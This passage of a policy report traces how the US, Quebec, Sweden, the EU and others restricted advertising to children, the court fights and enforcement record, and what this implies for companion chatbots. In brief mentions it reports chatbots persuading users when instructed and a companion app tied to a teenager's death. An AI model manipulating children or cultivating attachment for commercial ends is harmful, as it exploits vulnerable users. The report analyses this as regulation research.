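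| US: FTC staff proposals, 1978 (never adopted) | Varied: the youngest children, then about 8 and over | Unfairness and deception; harm | Ban on all television advertising to the youngest; ban or counter-advertising for sugared products |
| US: Children's Television Act, 1990 | Programmes for children aged 12 and under | Commercial pressure | Limit of 10.5 or 12 minutes an hour |
| US: COPPA, 1998 | Under 13 | Personal data | Parental consent |
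| Quebec: Consumer Protection Act, 1978 | Under 13 | Unfairness; commercial pressure | Ban in all media, with a three-factor test |
| Sweden: Radio and Television Act, 2010 | Under 12 | Unfairness | Ban on television advertising aimed at children; none around their programmes |
| Norway: Broadcasting Act, 1992 | Children, with no age in the act itself | Unfairness; commercial pressure | Ban on broadcast advertising aimed at children or connected with their programmes |
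| EU: Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, 2005 | "Children", undefined | Strain on families; unfairness | Ban on direct exhortation to buy or to ask adults to buy |
| EU: audiovisual media directive, 2010 | Under 18 | Abuse of trust; unfairness | Ban on exploiting minors' special trust or inexperience |
| EU: Digital Services Act, 2022 | Under 18 | Personal data | Ban on advertising based on profiling |
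| UK: less healthy food restrictions, 2026 | None; they cover all audiences | Harm from the product | Daytime and evening ban on television until 9; ban on paid online advertising |
| Brazil: Consumer Defence Code, 1990, and Resolution 163, 2014 | Under 12 | Unfairness | Ban on abusive advertising, with a list of features that appeal to children |
| Brazil: Digital ECA, 2025 | Under 18 | Personal data | Ban on profiling and emotional analysis for targeting advertising |

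## How were the restrictions fought in courts and legislatures?

Companies fought the three most ambitious restrictions on advertising to children. The FTC staff's proposals failed after Congress cut the agency's powers. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld Quebec's ban by three votes to two. Sweden kept its ban but could not apply it to channels that broadcast from other European countries.

### The FTC and the "national nanny"

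The FTC opened its proceeding in April 1978. On 1 March, the *Washington Post*, usually sympathetic to the agency, had called the plan a "preposterous intervention that would turn the agency into a great national nanny", according to MacLeod, Brunins and Kertesz, in *Three Rules and a Constitution*. An advertising lobbyist told the FTC's chairman, Pertschuk, with delight that the attack had come "not from our guys but from their guy". Pertschuk (1981) thought the mockery did more damage than sober questions about free speech would have done. It showed industry that the proceeding could be attacked, and members of Congress that they could stop it at little political risk.

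The opponents raised $16 million. Westen says this was equal to a quarter of the FTC's budget, and that nobody had ever raised so much to fight an agency's rule. Makers of cereal, sugar, sweets and toys joined the campaign, along with broadcasters and wheat farmers. Cigarette companies, which expected to be the next target, also joined. Westen came to regret proposing every remedy at once, because it united industries that might have ignored a narrower rule.

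Trade associations and companies also went to court to have Pertschuk removed from the proceeding, arguing that he had made up his mind before the hearings began. His speeches helped their case. Mnookin and Foote, who portray him as a true believer, quote him as beginning an explanation of the agency's involvement with "Setting legal theory aside". Judge Gerhard Gesell disqualified him in November 1978, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision a year later. The judges reasoned that a commissioner who writes a general rule acts more like a legislator than a judge, and legislators may hold strong views. To remove him, the challengers would have needed clear and convincing evidence that his mind was unalterably closed. Pertschuk withdrew anyway so that the proceeding would look fair, which left four commissioners to vote.

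The lasting damage came from Congress, which had to renew the FTC's authorisation every three years. *The FTC in the 1980's* (Riegel, 1981) describes how business groups used the renewal bill to attack the agency on several fronts. The resulting act of 1980 barred the FTC from using unfairness as the ground for a rule in the children's advertising proceeding or any "substantially similar" one, and that bar is still law. Unfairness was the argument that best fitted the staff's evidence. The FTC could still argue that advertising to children was deceptive, and it could still sue a single company over an unfair practice.

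In March 1981 the staff recommended ending the proceeding. MacLeod and colleagues, one of them a former director of an FTC bureau, compare the staff's final report with the 1978 report that started the proceeding. In 1978 the staff had called advertising to children "unconscionable" and blamed it for conflict between children and parents. By 1981 they had dropped both claims, but they still maintained that young children can't properly evaluate commercials and that children aged six and under trust them indiscriminately. However, they could not show that advertising changed children's attitudes to food, or that the advertised foods were causing tooth decay. They thought that only a ban offered any hope of solving the problem, but that it was impractical because it would cover both too much and too little.

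Young children watched many of the same programs as older viewers, so no threshold the staff tried had worked. For the same reason, a ban would have taken advertising away from older viewers and still missed the small children who were watching comedies for adults. The staff also considered a rule against advertisements "aimed at" young children, but did not know whether to judge this by the advertiser's intent or by the advertisement's effect. An advertiser can deny its intent, and a commercial that appeals to a five-year-old may also appeal to a ten-year-old.

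Westen blames politics for the outcome more than MacLeod and colleagues do, but their accounts overlap. Westen admits that the staff had not solved the practical problems, and MacLeod and colleagues admit that political pressure prompted the new look at the evidence. President Reagan's new chairman opposed the rule, so by the spring of 1981 it no longer had enough votes to pass, but even a commission more favorable to the rule would still have had to define the audience.

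### Irwin Toy and the Quebec ban

The staff's final report had more influence in Canada. In 1980 Quebec's consumer agency warned the toy manufacturer Irwin Toy several times about its advertising, and in November the company asked a court to declare the ban invalid, according to Quimbee's *Irwin Toy Ltd. V. Attorney General Quebec*. The company lost at trial. OJEN's *Landmark Case* explains that the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms then came into force, which allowed Irwin Toy to argue on appeal that the ban violated its freedom of expression. Quebec's Court of Appeal agreed. The province appealed to the Supreme Court of Canada, which issued the final ruling, *Irwin Toy Ltd. v. Québec (Procureur général)* (1989), on 27 April 1989.

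The majority (Chief Justice Dickson and Justices Lamer and Wilson) defined expression broadly, as any activity that attempts to convey a meaning, whatever the meaning, unless it takes a violent form. Even parking a car could count if the driver did it as a protest. A toy commercial conveys a meaning, so the Charter protected it.

The judges then asked whether Quebec had meant to restrict expression or had done so only as a side effect. They found that the ban infringed the Charter because Quebec had meant to keep a particular kind of message from children. If the restriction had been a side effect, Irwin Toy would have had to show that its commercials served one of the values behind free expression, such as the search for truth or participation in political decisions.

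Section 1 of the Charter allows a government to limit a right if it can justify the limit as reasonable in a free and democratic society. Quebec had to show that its aim was important, that the ban served the aim, that it restricted expression no more than was reasonably necessary, and that its benefits were in proportion to its harms.

The majority relied heavily on the FTC staff's 1981 report to assess the importance of the aim. They concluded from its findings about young children's credulity that television advertising directed at them is "per se manipulative". The report was more than two years newer than Quebec's act, but the judges accepted it because a government may use the best current evidence to show that an old aim still matters.

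That evidence was strongest for children up to about six, but the ban covered everyone under 13. The majority acknowledged that the research on older children was less clear, but held that a legislature faced with conflicting studies may draw a reasonable line and that judges should not substitute their own. The company also argued that Quebec could have relied on a voluntary industry code, as other provinces did. The majority replied that Quebec did not have to choose the mildest measure. Advertisers could still address parents, and if the ban cost them some revenue, they could find other ways to market toys.

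Irwin Toy also argued that the test for whether an advertisement is directed at children was too vague to count as law. The court found the test workable, because the act listed the factors for judges to consider and laws are seldom perfectly precise. The FTC's staff had failed to solve a similar problem when they looked for a single measurable threshold to use in a general rule, whereas Quebec left borderline cases to judgement.

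Justice McIntyre dissented, joined by Justice Beetz. He saw no proof that advertising had put children's welfare at risk, and thought a total ban below an arbitrary age made no attempt at proportionality. He also found it ironic that people who restrict expression so often claim to be helping those whose rights they restrict. The two sides disagreed partly about what Quebec had to prove. The majority thought it enough that advertisers were manipulating children who could not recognise persuasion, while McIntyre wanted evidence that the children were harmed. The FTC's staff had found good evidence of such manipulation but not enough evidence of harm.

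### De Agostini and advertising from abroad

Sweden's ban met a different difficulty in European law. Kabel (1997) explains in *Three Swedish TV Cases Interpreting the `Television without Frontiers' Directive* that the channel TV3 broadcast by satellite from England to Sweden, Denmark and Norway, with the same pictures everywhere and sound in the local language. TV3 and the Swedish channel TV4 both ran a commercial for a children's magazine about dinosaurs, which the Italian De Agostini group printed in Italy and distributed in Sweden. Sweden's consumer ombudsman tried to stop the commercial, and the Swedish Market Court asked the European Court of Justice how far European law allowed this.

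In July 1997 the European Court of Justice ruled that Sweden could not apply its ban to TV3. Under the European television directive, each member state supervised the broadcasters based in its territory, and the other states had to let their programmes in. The directive already contained rules to protect minors from advertising. The Swedish ban would have added a second set of controls in the country where TV3's viewers lived, which the directive was meant to prevent.

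Sweden could still act against misleading commercials from abroad and impose stricter rules on broadcasters based in Sweden, as European Voice (1997) reported. But even the ban on TV4 might have burdened imported magazines more than Swedish ones if, as De Agostini argued, television was the only effective way for a foreign publisher to enter the Swedish market. *The Market Court's Judgement in the De Agostini-Case* (Hillerström, 1999) lists this question of free movement among those the Swedish court then had to decide.

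Sweden lost the case because it had a national rule in a shared market. The case had little to do with free speech and nothing to do with what children understand. A rule for the whole European Union avoids this problem. The Digital Services Act, for example, covers platforms that serve Europeans wherever the company is based. A country or American state that regulates chatbots on its own could have a problem like Sweden's, since an operator can run the system from almost anywhere.

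### Commercial speech in the United States

American advertising gained constitutional protection only two years before the FTC's proceeding. In 1976 the Supreme Court struck down Virginia's ban on advertising the prices of prescription drugs, partly, as MacLeod and colleagues point out, on the strength of the FTC's own research. In the *Central Hudson* case of 1980 the court set out the test that judges still use for restrictions on commercial speech:

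- the speech must concern something lawful and must not be misleading, or the government may simply ban it;
- otherwise, the government must have a substantial interest in restricting it;
- the restriction must directly advance that interest;
- the restriction must not be more extensive than necessary, which later cases soften to a reasonable fit between the aim and the means.

At the first step, a state could defend a ban on advertising to young children by arguing that an advertisement is misleading if its audience can't tell it is an advertisement. The Supreme Court has never ruled on this argument. At the last step, audiences that include both children and adults are again a problem for the state. In 2001 the court struck down a Massachusetts rule against outdoor advertising for cigars and smokeless tobacco within 1,000 feet of a school or playground, because it would have kept lawful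 advertisements from adults across most of the state's big cities.

Paid promotion in a chatbot's replies to a child should be fairly easy to restrict, because it is commercial speech and a young child may well not recognise it. Each conversation also normally has one listener, so the difficulty is finding out that listener's age rather than dealing with a mixed audience of adults and children.

Much of what a companion chatbot says probably falls outside commercial speech, the core of which is speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction. An offer to upgrade for ten dollars a month fits that definition, but a companion that tells a girl it missed her is not proposing a sale. The operator may earn more if she stays, but film studios and novelists also earn money by holding people's attention, and American courts fully protect their work. A law against such statements by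 a companion would restrict speech because of its content. Judges normally apply strict scrutiny to these laws, and few survive it, because the government must have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it.

In the example of the girl who wants a dragon, a state could restrict the suggestion about the purple one under the looser test if the toy company paid for it. If nobody paid, the same suggestion might have stronger protection. American law may therefore give states the most power over chatbot messages that most resemble television commercials, and the least over persuasion that works through a child's relationship with the chatbot when nothing is for sale.

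The closest precedent is probably *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. California argued that games were different because the player takes part. The majority answered that good books also draw readers in, and that interactivity was a matter of degree. They also dismissed the state's psychological studies, which showed at best a correlation between violent games and aggression. This standard of proof is much stricter than the one in *Irwin Toy*, where the Canadian majority let the legislature choose between conflicting studies. The same research on chatbots and children could therefore be enough to uphold a law in Canada but not in the United States.

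A state's rule is more likely to survive in court if it doesn't depend on what the chatbot says. Judges apply a more lenient test, intermediate scrutiny, to rules that are neutral about content, such as a limit on night-time notifications. People often disagree about whether a rule is neutral. An official can enforce a ban on "emotionally manipulative" replies only by reading the replies, even though the ban sounds like a rule about design.

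### Garcia v Character Technologies

All this assumes that a chatbot's output is speech. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, comparing its chatbots to video game characters, as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) explains.

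On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, including the one for product liability, but dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why words "strung together" by a language model are speech, and that she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech", according to Legal Newsline. She limited this to "at this stage", leaving the question open. She also accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive the chatbots' output, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Judge rejects AI chatbots' free speech defense following teen's death*.

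Civil-liberties groups criticised the ruling. The free-speech organisation FIRE supported an immediate appeal and, in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, called Conway's analysis "cursory". Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that AI has become an integral tool for communicating, finding information and creating knowledge, so whether its output counts as speech matters far beyond companion apps. Developers choose what a model learns from and how a character should talk, much as a game designer does. Users ask about politics, religion and their own bodies. If none of the answers count as speech, the First Amendment would not stop a government from dictating them. Becca Branum, a civil-liberties lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, gives the example of a law that lets chatbots recognise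 only two genders.

The objection is strong against a ruling that chatbot output has no protection at all, but weaker against the lawsuit itself. Garcia (2025) complained to a Senate committee mainly about how the product works, including a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". A court could hold a company liable for such a feature without approving or forbidding any opinion. Users' right to receive information, which Conway accepted, might also be enough to defeat Branum's hypothetical law, even if the company is not speaking.

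In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media, Justice Barrett also expressed doubt about who is speaking. She wondered whether a company that leaves content decisions to an AI model has made an expressive choice of its own. The strongest answer is that the company chose the model and its instructions, although it did not choose or foresee the particular sentence a child reads.

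Character.AI and its co-defendant Google settled Garcia's case and several others in January 2026, before any higher court had decided the matter. Conway's ruling remains a preliminary decision by one trial judge, which other courts may follow or ignore.

### Age checks and professional talk

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages. It applied intermediate scrutiny because minors have no right to see such material and because it considered the burden on adults incidental. The decision helps a state that wants to keep minors away from sexual chatbots. It should help much less with a friendly chatbot, since minors do have a right to most ordinary speech. NetChoice (2024), a trade association of large internet companies, makes the same argument about minors' rights in a challenge to a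 California social media law, citing a 1975 Supreme Court decision. It also argues that a state may not obstruct adults in order to protect minors.

Some courts have nevertheless allowed restrictions that extend beyond pornography. In June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media. In *Netchoice stories*, Masnick and Gellis attack the decision as the product of a moral panic and say they had warned that *Paxton* would spread. In July the Supreme Court allowed Texas to enforce a law that requires app stores to get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app (Law360, *Supreme Court Lets Texas Age Verification Law Stand*). That law can cover chatbot apps without mentioning them.

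The other decision, *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), favours the companies. A counsellor who worked only by talking challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, meaning therapy that aims to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. The Supreme Court held that, as applied to her, the ban restricted speech based on viewpoint, and that the lower courts should have tested it more strictly. A state that wants to regulate a companion's emotional support as therapy can therefore no longer assume that talk has less protection when it is treatment. The industry group NetChoice (2026) already quotes the decision in a complaint against Minnesota's warning labels for social media. But Colorado had forbidden one side of a disputed question, and a rule that limited companions regardless of the views they expressed would not have that defect.

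### The lawsuits of 2026

Nobody seems to have challenged the constitutionality of a law written specifically for companion chatbots, so the nearest cases concern social media and other kinds of AI.

Judges have been sceptical of laws that limit or block minors' access to social media. In February 2026 a federal judge halted Virginia's default limit of one hour a day for under-16s, finding that NetChoice would probably win its First Amendment challenge (Kalau, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*, 2026). In June another judge blocked Nebraska's requirements for age verification and parental consent but let stand a provision for a dashboard that shows parents a minor's posts and messages (MediaPost, *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*, 2026). Both rulings were preliminary, but they suggest that laws that help parents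 supervise minors are more likely to survive a legal challenge than laws that restrict minors' access.

California has had more success with a law that bars social media companies from giving minors personalised feeds without a parent's consent. The state said it was targeting addictive design. In August a federal judge refused to block the law, describing such feeds as a "mirror" of users' own interests rather than speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). A state could make a similar argument about a companion chatbot that learns what a child likes and reflects it back. The comparison is imperfect, because a feed arranges posts that other people wrote, while a chatbot composes new sentences. If the judge is right about feeds, a chatbot's memory and personalisation may be easier to regulate than its words.

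The direct challenges to AI laws have come from Elon Musk's company xAI. It sued Colorado over a law that requires developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and raised six constitutional claims, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. It also sued Minnesota over a ban on technology for making fake nude images of real people, according to Levy and Ortutay (2026), *Elon Musk's xAI sues Minnesota over its first-in-the-nation law banning nudification technology*. In September a judge refused to block the Minnesota ban, finding that the balance of harms heavily favoured the state. Fake nude images have an identifiable victim, so the ruling is little guide to how a court would treat a law on chatbots that only keep a child company.

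Companies can make a privacy argument that does not depend on whether chatbot output counts as speech. To treat children differently, a service has to know who is a child, so it may have to collect sensitive information from everyone. *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* (Sugue, 2026) reports that NetChoice makes this argument in its November 2026 suit against Vermont's children's design code, and also objects that the state demands "proportionate" age assurance without defining it or promising that any method will be enough. A legislature could answer the second objection by listing acceptable methods, but the privacy objection is harder to answer. Even if a state required companies to delete the data or estimate ages less intrusively, adults would still have to go through a check to keep talking to a chatbot.

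Companies also object to having to deliver government messages. NetChoice sued New York in November over warnings on social media, and Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, accuses the state of turning websites into its mouthpieces. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has applied a lenient test to laws that require factual and uncontroversial information in advertising. A notice that the user is talking to a computer program is factual and hard to dispute, so it should be easier to defend than a health warning based on contested research. But the test was made for commercial speech, and the operator of a companion chatbot would argue that its conversations aren't commercial speech.

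States can also sue without passing a new law. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, thinks Florida's suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT gives other plaintiffs a model to follow and shows legislators which features they might prohibit, whether or not Florida wins.

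## Were the restrictions enforced, and did they change anything?

Broadcasters and advertisers mostly obeyed the restrictions on television advertising, and those that broke them seldom faced large penalties. It is harder to tell whether the restrictions changed what children wanted and ate. The best evidence comes from Quebec, where the ban seems to have reduced some purchases, but neither of the two main studies has data from before the ban.

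### Warnings and fines in Quebec

A case in Quebec can start with a complaint from a consumer or an association, or with the consumer agency's own checks. The Office de la protection du consommateur's *Mémoire présenté à la Commission spéciale sur les impacts des écrans* (2025), a brief to a parliamentary committee, sets out what the agency can do next. It can send a reminder asking the company to comply and explain how it will do so. A formal notice of non-compliance is more serious because it stays on the company's public record for three years. The agency's president can also accept a voluntary undertaking or ask a court for an injunction. To get a conviction, the prosecutor has to prove that the message was commercial advertising and was directed at children under 13.

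In 2009 the food company Saputo pleaded guilty over promoting its Igor muffins with a dancing gorilla at daycare centres and on the internet. Just Food reported that the agency accused it of up to 30 violations and the fines could reach C$60,000. Saputo paid C$44,000, which was probably a pittance compared with the sales from the campaign, according to the blog Weighty Matters (2009).

Six other food companies pleaded guilty between 2009 and 2015, according to a list compiled by someone who had asked for the records and reproduced in the Office de la protection du consommateur's *Votre demande d'accès à l'information du 17 août 2022* (2022). General Mills advertised Lucky Charms on a website, Burger King gave away toys, and Kellogg offered Rice Krispies colouring and craft activities. Coca-Cola put Fanta branding in a water play area at an amusement park. Only McDonald's and the meat company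 Maple Leaf broke the law with television commercials.

A health coalition started at least two of these cases. It complained about Maple Leaf's sausage commercial in September 2010, and the company pleaded guilty in June 2012, according to Coalition Poids' *Publicité aux enfants* (2012). The Fanta case also took about two years from complaint to conviction (Coalition Poids, 2015).

Recent enforcement has consisted mainly of warnings. The Office de la protection du consommateur sent 24 reminders and one infraction notice about advertising to children between May 2020 and May 2023, according to its *Votre demande d'accès à l'information du 9 mai 2023* (2023). That is about eight reminders a year in a province with more than a million children under 13. This low number could mean that companies obey the law or that violations go unnoticed.

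The agency can obtain larger penalties. In February 2026 the retailer Canadian Tire had to pay C$1,287,550 for advertising false discounts, almost thirty times what Saputo paid and the highest penalty so far under the consumer protection act (CHIP FM's *False Discounts*, 2026). A legal commentary on Mondaq describes the case as a departure from the agency's usual warnings and smaller penalties. Since January 2025 companies can face fines of up to C$175,000 per offence, or in some cases up to 5% of worldwide turnover.

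### Hot Wheels and the FCC

In the United States, the FCC relies heavily on television stations to report on themselves. Each station certifies every year that it has kept to the limits on advertising in children's programmes, and again when it applies to renew its licence.

The broadcaster Sinclair reported that it had accidentally shown a commercial for a Hot Wheels toy garage eleven times during eight episodes of *Team Hot Wheels* in November and December 2018. The FCC treats a programme about a product as one long commercial if it contains advertisements for that product. All thirty minutes of each episode therefore counted as advertising, far above the limit for children's programmes. The FCC did not have to show that any child was confused or bought the toy.

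The case was easy to prove but took years to resolve. The FCC proposed fines in 2022 and in 2024 confirmed a total of $3,334,000 against 19 station groups (FCC's *In the Matter of Cunningham Broadcasting Corporation, et al*). Sinclair's share was $2,652,000. In June 2025 Sinclair settled for $500,000, which also covered several unrelated matters, and the FCC renewed its licences (FCC's *Sinclair Broadcast Group, LLC, Applications for Renewal of License and Pending Matters*, 2025). By then, a child who was seven when the commercial ran was 13 or 14 and too old for the rule to protect.

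People disagree about whether the settlement was fair. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, had objected to the larger fine because it counted each showing of the commercial as a separate violation. Christopher Terry, a professor of media law, called the settlement "a sweetheart deal" for a repeat offender friendly to President Trump (Communications Daily's *FCC Settles $2.6 Million Forfeiture Against Sinclair for $500,000*, 2025). A month later, TelevisaUnivision agreed to pay $300,000 to end an investigation into how many minutes of advertising it had aired (HispanicAd's *Twin 'KidVid' Violations Resolved As TelevisaUnivision Inks Consent Decree*).

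Sweden's consumer ombudsman mostly seeks court orders instead of fines. The court can forbid an advertisement and set a sum that the company must pay if it runs the advertisement again. A company may therefore lose only its campaign for a first breach. After the *De Agostini* ruling, the ombudsman could not apply the ban to channels broadcasting from other European countries.

### Privacy cases and the size of the fines

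The largest payments have come from privacy cases. In 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million to the FTC and New York State, which had accused YouTube of tracking viewers of children's channels without their parents' consent to target advertising. YouTube maintained that it was a service for people over 13, but it had told toy companies how well it reached young children, which was strong evidence that it knew children were watching.

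The settlement required YouTube to ask channel owners which videos were for children, and YouTube stopped showing personalised advertisements on those videos. In 2025 Disney agreed to pay $10 million for failing to mark some of its videos as being for children, which meant that children watching them could still be tracked.

The table compares payments with the company's total revenue in the same year or the nearest one.

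| Case | Payment | Yearly revenue | Time needed to earn the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saputo, 2009 | C$44,000 | About C$5.8 billion | 4 minutes |
| Google (YouTube), 2019 | $170 million | About $162 billion | 9 hours |
| Sinclair, 2025 | $500,000 | About $3.5 billion | 75 minutes |
| TelevisaUnivision, 2025 | $300,000 | About $5 billion | 30 minutes |
| Disney, 2025 | $10 million | About $94 billion | 1 hour |

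Comparing the fines with Saputo's total revenue may understate their effect, since muffins for children were a tiny part of its business. It would be fairer to compare them with the profit from the illegal advertising, but companies do not publish that figure. A prosecution also brings legal costs and bad publicity. Still, C$44,000 alone seems very unlikely to deter a company of that size.

### Where the advertising went

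Most of the effect of Quebec's ban came from companies that obeyed it. *The effects of Quebec's legislation prohibiting advertising intended for children* (Federal-Provincial Committee on Advertising Intended for Children, 1985) cites an estimate that the ban had cost Quebec C$8.2 million in advertising, when the province's total was about C$700 million a year. Hasbro, Tonka and Wrigley were among the companies that cut or stopped their advertising there.

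Children's television also shrank. Between 1979 and 1983 Montreal's two private stations cut their children's programmes from 30.5 to 15.5 hours a week, while children's programming in Toronto grew by 19%. The ban probably contributed, but a second study, covering 1977 to 1983, found that a private Toronto station cut its children's programmes by 28%. The Montreal stations replaced children's programmes with family programmes, which brought in more advertising, and seem to have lost no revenue overall. Something similar may have happened on YouTube, where Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that children's channels produced about 13% less after the 2019 settlement.

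Children still saw some advertising on American stations, whose commercials Quebec could not control. These stations' share of Montreal children's viewing rose from 9% to 20% between 1979 and 1983. Among French-speaking children, however, the share was 7% in 1981 and 6% in 1984, so the language barrier gave the ban some protection that a law in an English-speaking province would have lacked.

Advertisers also moved to newspapers, billboards and shop displays, or addressed parents instead. This was expensive. The head of a Montreal production company estimated that Irwin Toy's advertising costs had risen sixfold while its commercials had become ten times less effective. He had reason to exaggerate, because he had lost much of Irwin Toy's business to the ban. But advertisers would have had little reason to fight for access to children if parents were just as easy to persuade.

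Later cases involved websites, games, packaging and influencers. Quebec's ban covers more than television, so the agency could prosecute General Mills over a website. The agency also treats influencers as advertisers if a company pays them, even if only in free products. Rules written for television or for paid advertising are easier to avoid.

Britain's new restrictions permit advertisements for a brand if they show no identifiable unhealthy product. In 2025 Emma Boyland's group at the University of Liverpool reported an experiment with 240 children aged 7 to 15. After five minutes of advertisements for unhealthy food, the children ate about 130 more calories that day than after advertisements for other things. Advertisements that showed only a brand had as much effect as those that showed the food. A company could therefore obey the British rules and still make children eat more.

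### What happened to children's purchases?

The 1985 committee had very little evidence about children themselves. Between 1979 and 1983, sales of powdered soft drinks per person fell by 13% in Quebec and rose by 4% in Canada as a whole, as the ban's supporters would have hoped. But sales of sweetened cereals rose by 17% in Quebec and fell by 1% in Canada. Quebecers also bought about a third less chocolate per person in 1983, but the committee had no earlier figures, so they may always have bought less.

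In 1990 the marketing researcher Marvin Goldberg compared English- and French-speaking children aged 9 to 12 in Montreal. The English-speaking children watched more American television, so the ban protected them less. They recognised more toys and had more children's cereals at home. In both language groups, children who watched more American commercial television had more of these cereals.

The comparison within language groups matters because French- and English-speaking families may have different tastes in breakfast. But it can't rule out that parents who allow more American television also give in more easily when their children ask for cereal. Goldberg's result is compatible with the rise in cereal sales, since Quebec families could have bought more than before but less than they would have without the ban.

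Tirtha Dhar and Kathy Baylis (2011) used household spending surveys from 1984 to 1992 to study the ban's effect on fast food purchases. If the ban worked, it should have affected French-speaking families with children in Quebec most. They compared those families with households without children, with English speakers and with households in Ontario. English-speaking households were less likely to be affected, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Study*. Each comparison rules out one alternative explanation. For example, if French speakers cook more at home whether or not they have children, the comparison with childless households will show it.

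Quebec's ban on advertising to children made a family an estimated 13% less likely to buy fast food in a given week, and reduced spending by an estimated $88 million a year. Families that did buy fast food spent about as much as before. These estimates come from the strongest study of the ban, but its data begin four years after the ban did. The estimates would be wrong if French-speaking parents in Quebec already had a reason to avoid fast food that other French speakers and other parents did not share. The study measured what households spent, not what children ate or weighed.

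A common objection is that advertising only moves customers from one brand to another. The Montreal Economic Institute's *Restricting the advertising of a product in order to reduce consumption* (2011) argues that restrictions do little to reduce consumption of established products such as fast food. Restrictions do seem to affect competition between brands. *Advertising Restrictions and Competition in the Children's Breakfast Cereal Industry* predicts that a ban helps well-known brands because new ones can't become known through advertising, and the older brands did have larger market shares in Quebec than elsewhere. But a ban can protect older brands and still reduce total sales, so this result does not contradict Dhar and Baylis.

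Experiments also suggest that food advertising makes children eat more, as well as influencing which brands they choose. The randomised trials reviewed by Boyland and colleagues gave evidence of moderate certainty that marketing increases how much children eat. The review found no clear effect on purchases and very little research on weight. It is therefore reasonable to expect a ban to reduce how much children eat, but nobody has shown that a ban makes them healthier.

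London banned advertisements for unhealthy food across its public transport network in February 2019. Amy Yau and colleagues (2022) compared the shopping of about 1,000 households in London with that of a similar number in the north of England. The average London household bought about 1,000 fewer calories (6.7%) a week from unhealthy products than expected from earlier trends and the northern households' purchases. This does not mean that London households bought less than before. The control group makes the study stronger than a before-and-after comparison, but London may have changed in other ways at the same time. The ban also covered advertising to adults, who do most of the shopping.

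Chile's 2016 law went much further. It put black warning labels on food high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories, limited how that food could be marketed to children under 14, and stopped schools from selling it. Lindsey Smith Taillie and colleagues (2020) found that households then bought about 24% less of the drinks covered by the law than expected from earlier trends. We can't tell how much the advertising limits contributed, because they were introduced nationwide together with the labels.

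Britain's restrictions of January 2026 are too new to have measurably affected obesity, and any effect may be hard to detect even later. The government forecast that they would remove 7.2 billion calories a year from children's diets, which is less than two calories a day for each of about 12 million children. Many companies also began to comply voluntarily in October 2025, so a study that treats January as the start would miss part of any change.

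### Can the industry regulate itself?

In many countries advertisers police themselves. The American advertising industry set up the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU) in 1974. CARU monitors advertising to children and asks companies to change anything that breaks its guidelines. It can't fine anyone, but it can refer a company to the FTC. One referral led to a case against the video app Musical.ly (now part of TikTok), which paid $5.7 million in 2019.

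Supporters of self-regulation point out that a request from CARU is faster than a case like Sinclair's, and that a voluntary code avoids most constitutional challenges. Canadian broadcasters and advertisers similarly argued to the 1985 committee that their own code already protected children without damaging business. Critics reply that the industry pays for the system and writes the rules, so it is unlikely to forbid anything very profitable.

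In a 2013 review, Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein found that industry-sponsored reports showed very high compliance with voluntary codes on food advertising to children, while independent studies still found a great deal of advertising for unhealthy food. Both can be right, because a company can comply fully with a weak code and still advertise unhealthy food. Large American food companies began promising in 2006 to advertise healthier products to children, but at first each company set its own nutritional standard. In 2009 Dale Kunkel and colleagues found that 69% of these companies' food advertisements to children were for products in the least healthy of three categories.

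Self-regulation seems most useful for correcting individual advertisements, especially when a regulator can step in if the company refuses. It seems much less likely to reduce the total amount of advertising that children see.

### When enforcement worked

Enforcement was easiest when the message was fixed and an investigator could inspect it. The FCC could count the Hot Wheels commercials because every viewer of an episode saw the same ones. Quebec's agency says targeted online advertising has made evidence harder to collect. Two people on the same web page may see different ads.

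Investigators also needed an advertiser they could identify and reach. They can trace a muffin campaign to the company that makes the muffins, but an influencer's recommendation is harder to trace if nobody has disclosed a payment. The agency thinks that even an unpaid recommendation might count as advertising if it encourages people to buy, but then there is no contract to find. The agency can prosecute foreign companies with a real connection to Quebec, though they may refuse to hand over evidence.

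Finally, enforcement depended on being able to define the audience. The FCC's limits apply to programmes made for children, and Quebec's agency considers the product, its presentation and audience figures. YouTube's claim to be a service for older users failed partly because it had advertised its young audience to toy companies. The FTC's staff never found a workable definition for their 1978 proposals.

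Even then, somebody had to notice the breach. The health coalition could complain about the sausage commercial because anyone with a television could see it.

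## How do conversational AI systems persuade, and what is known about their effect on children?

Unlike a television commercial, a chatbot's conversation with a child normally has no other audience, so most of what we know about how chatbots persuade comes from experiments. These experiments show that chatbots can persuade adults very effectively when a company instructs them to. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment with children, but there is evidence that children often trust talking machines and sometimes agree with a robot that is plainly wrong.

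### How a chatbot adapts to a child

The process starts when a child tells the chatbot something personal, as the girl in the dragon example does when she says that her brother broke her toy. According to Kopp, a quarter of American teenagers in a 2025 survey had told an AI companion their real name, their location or a secret.

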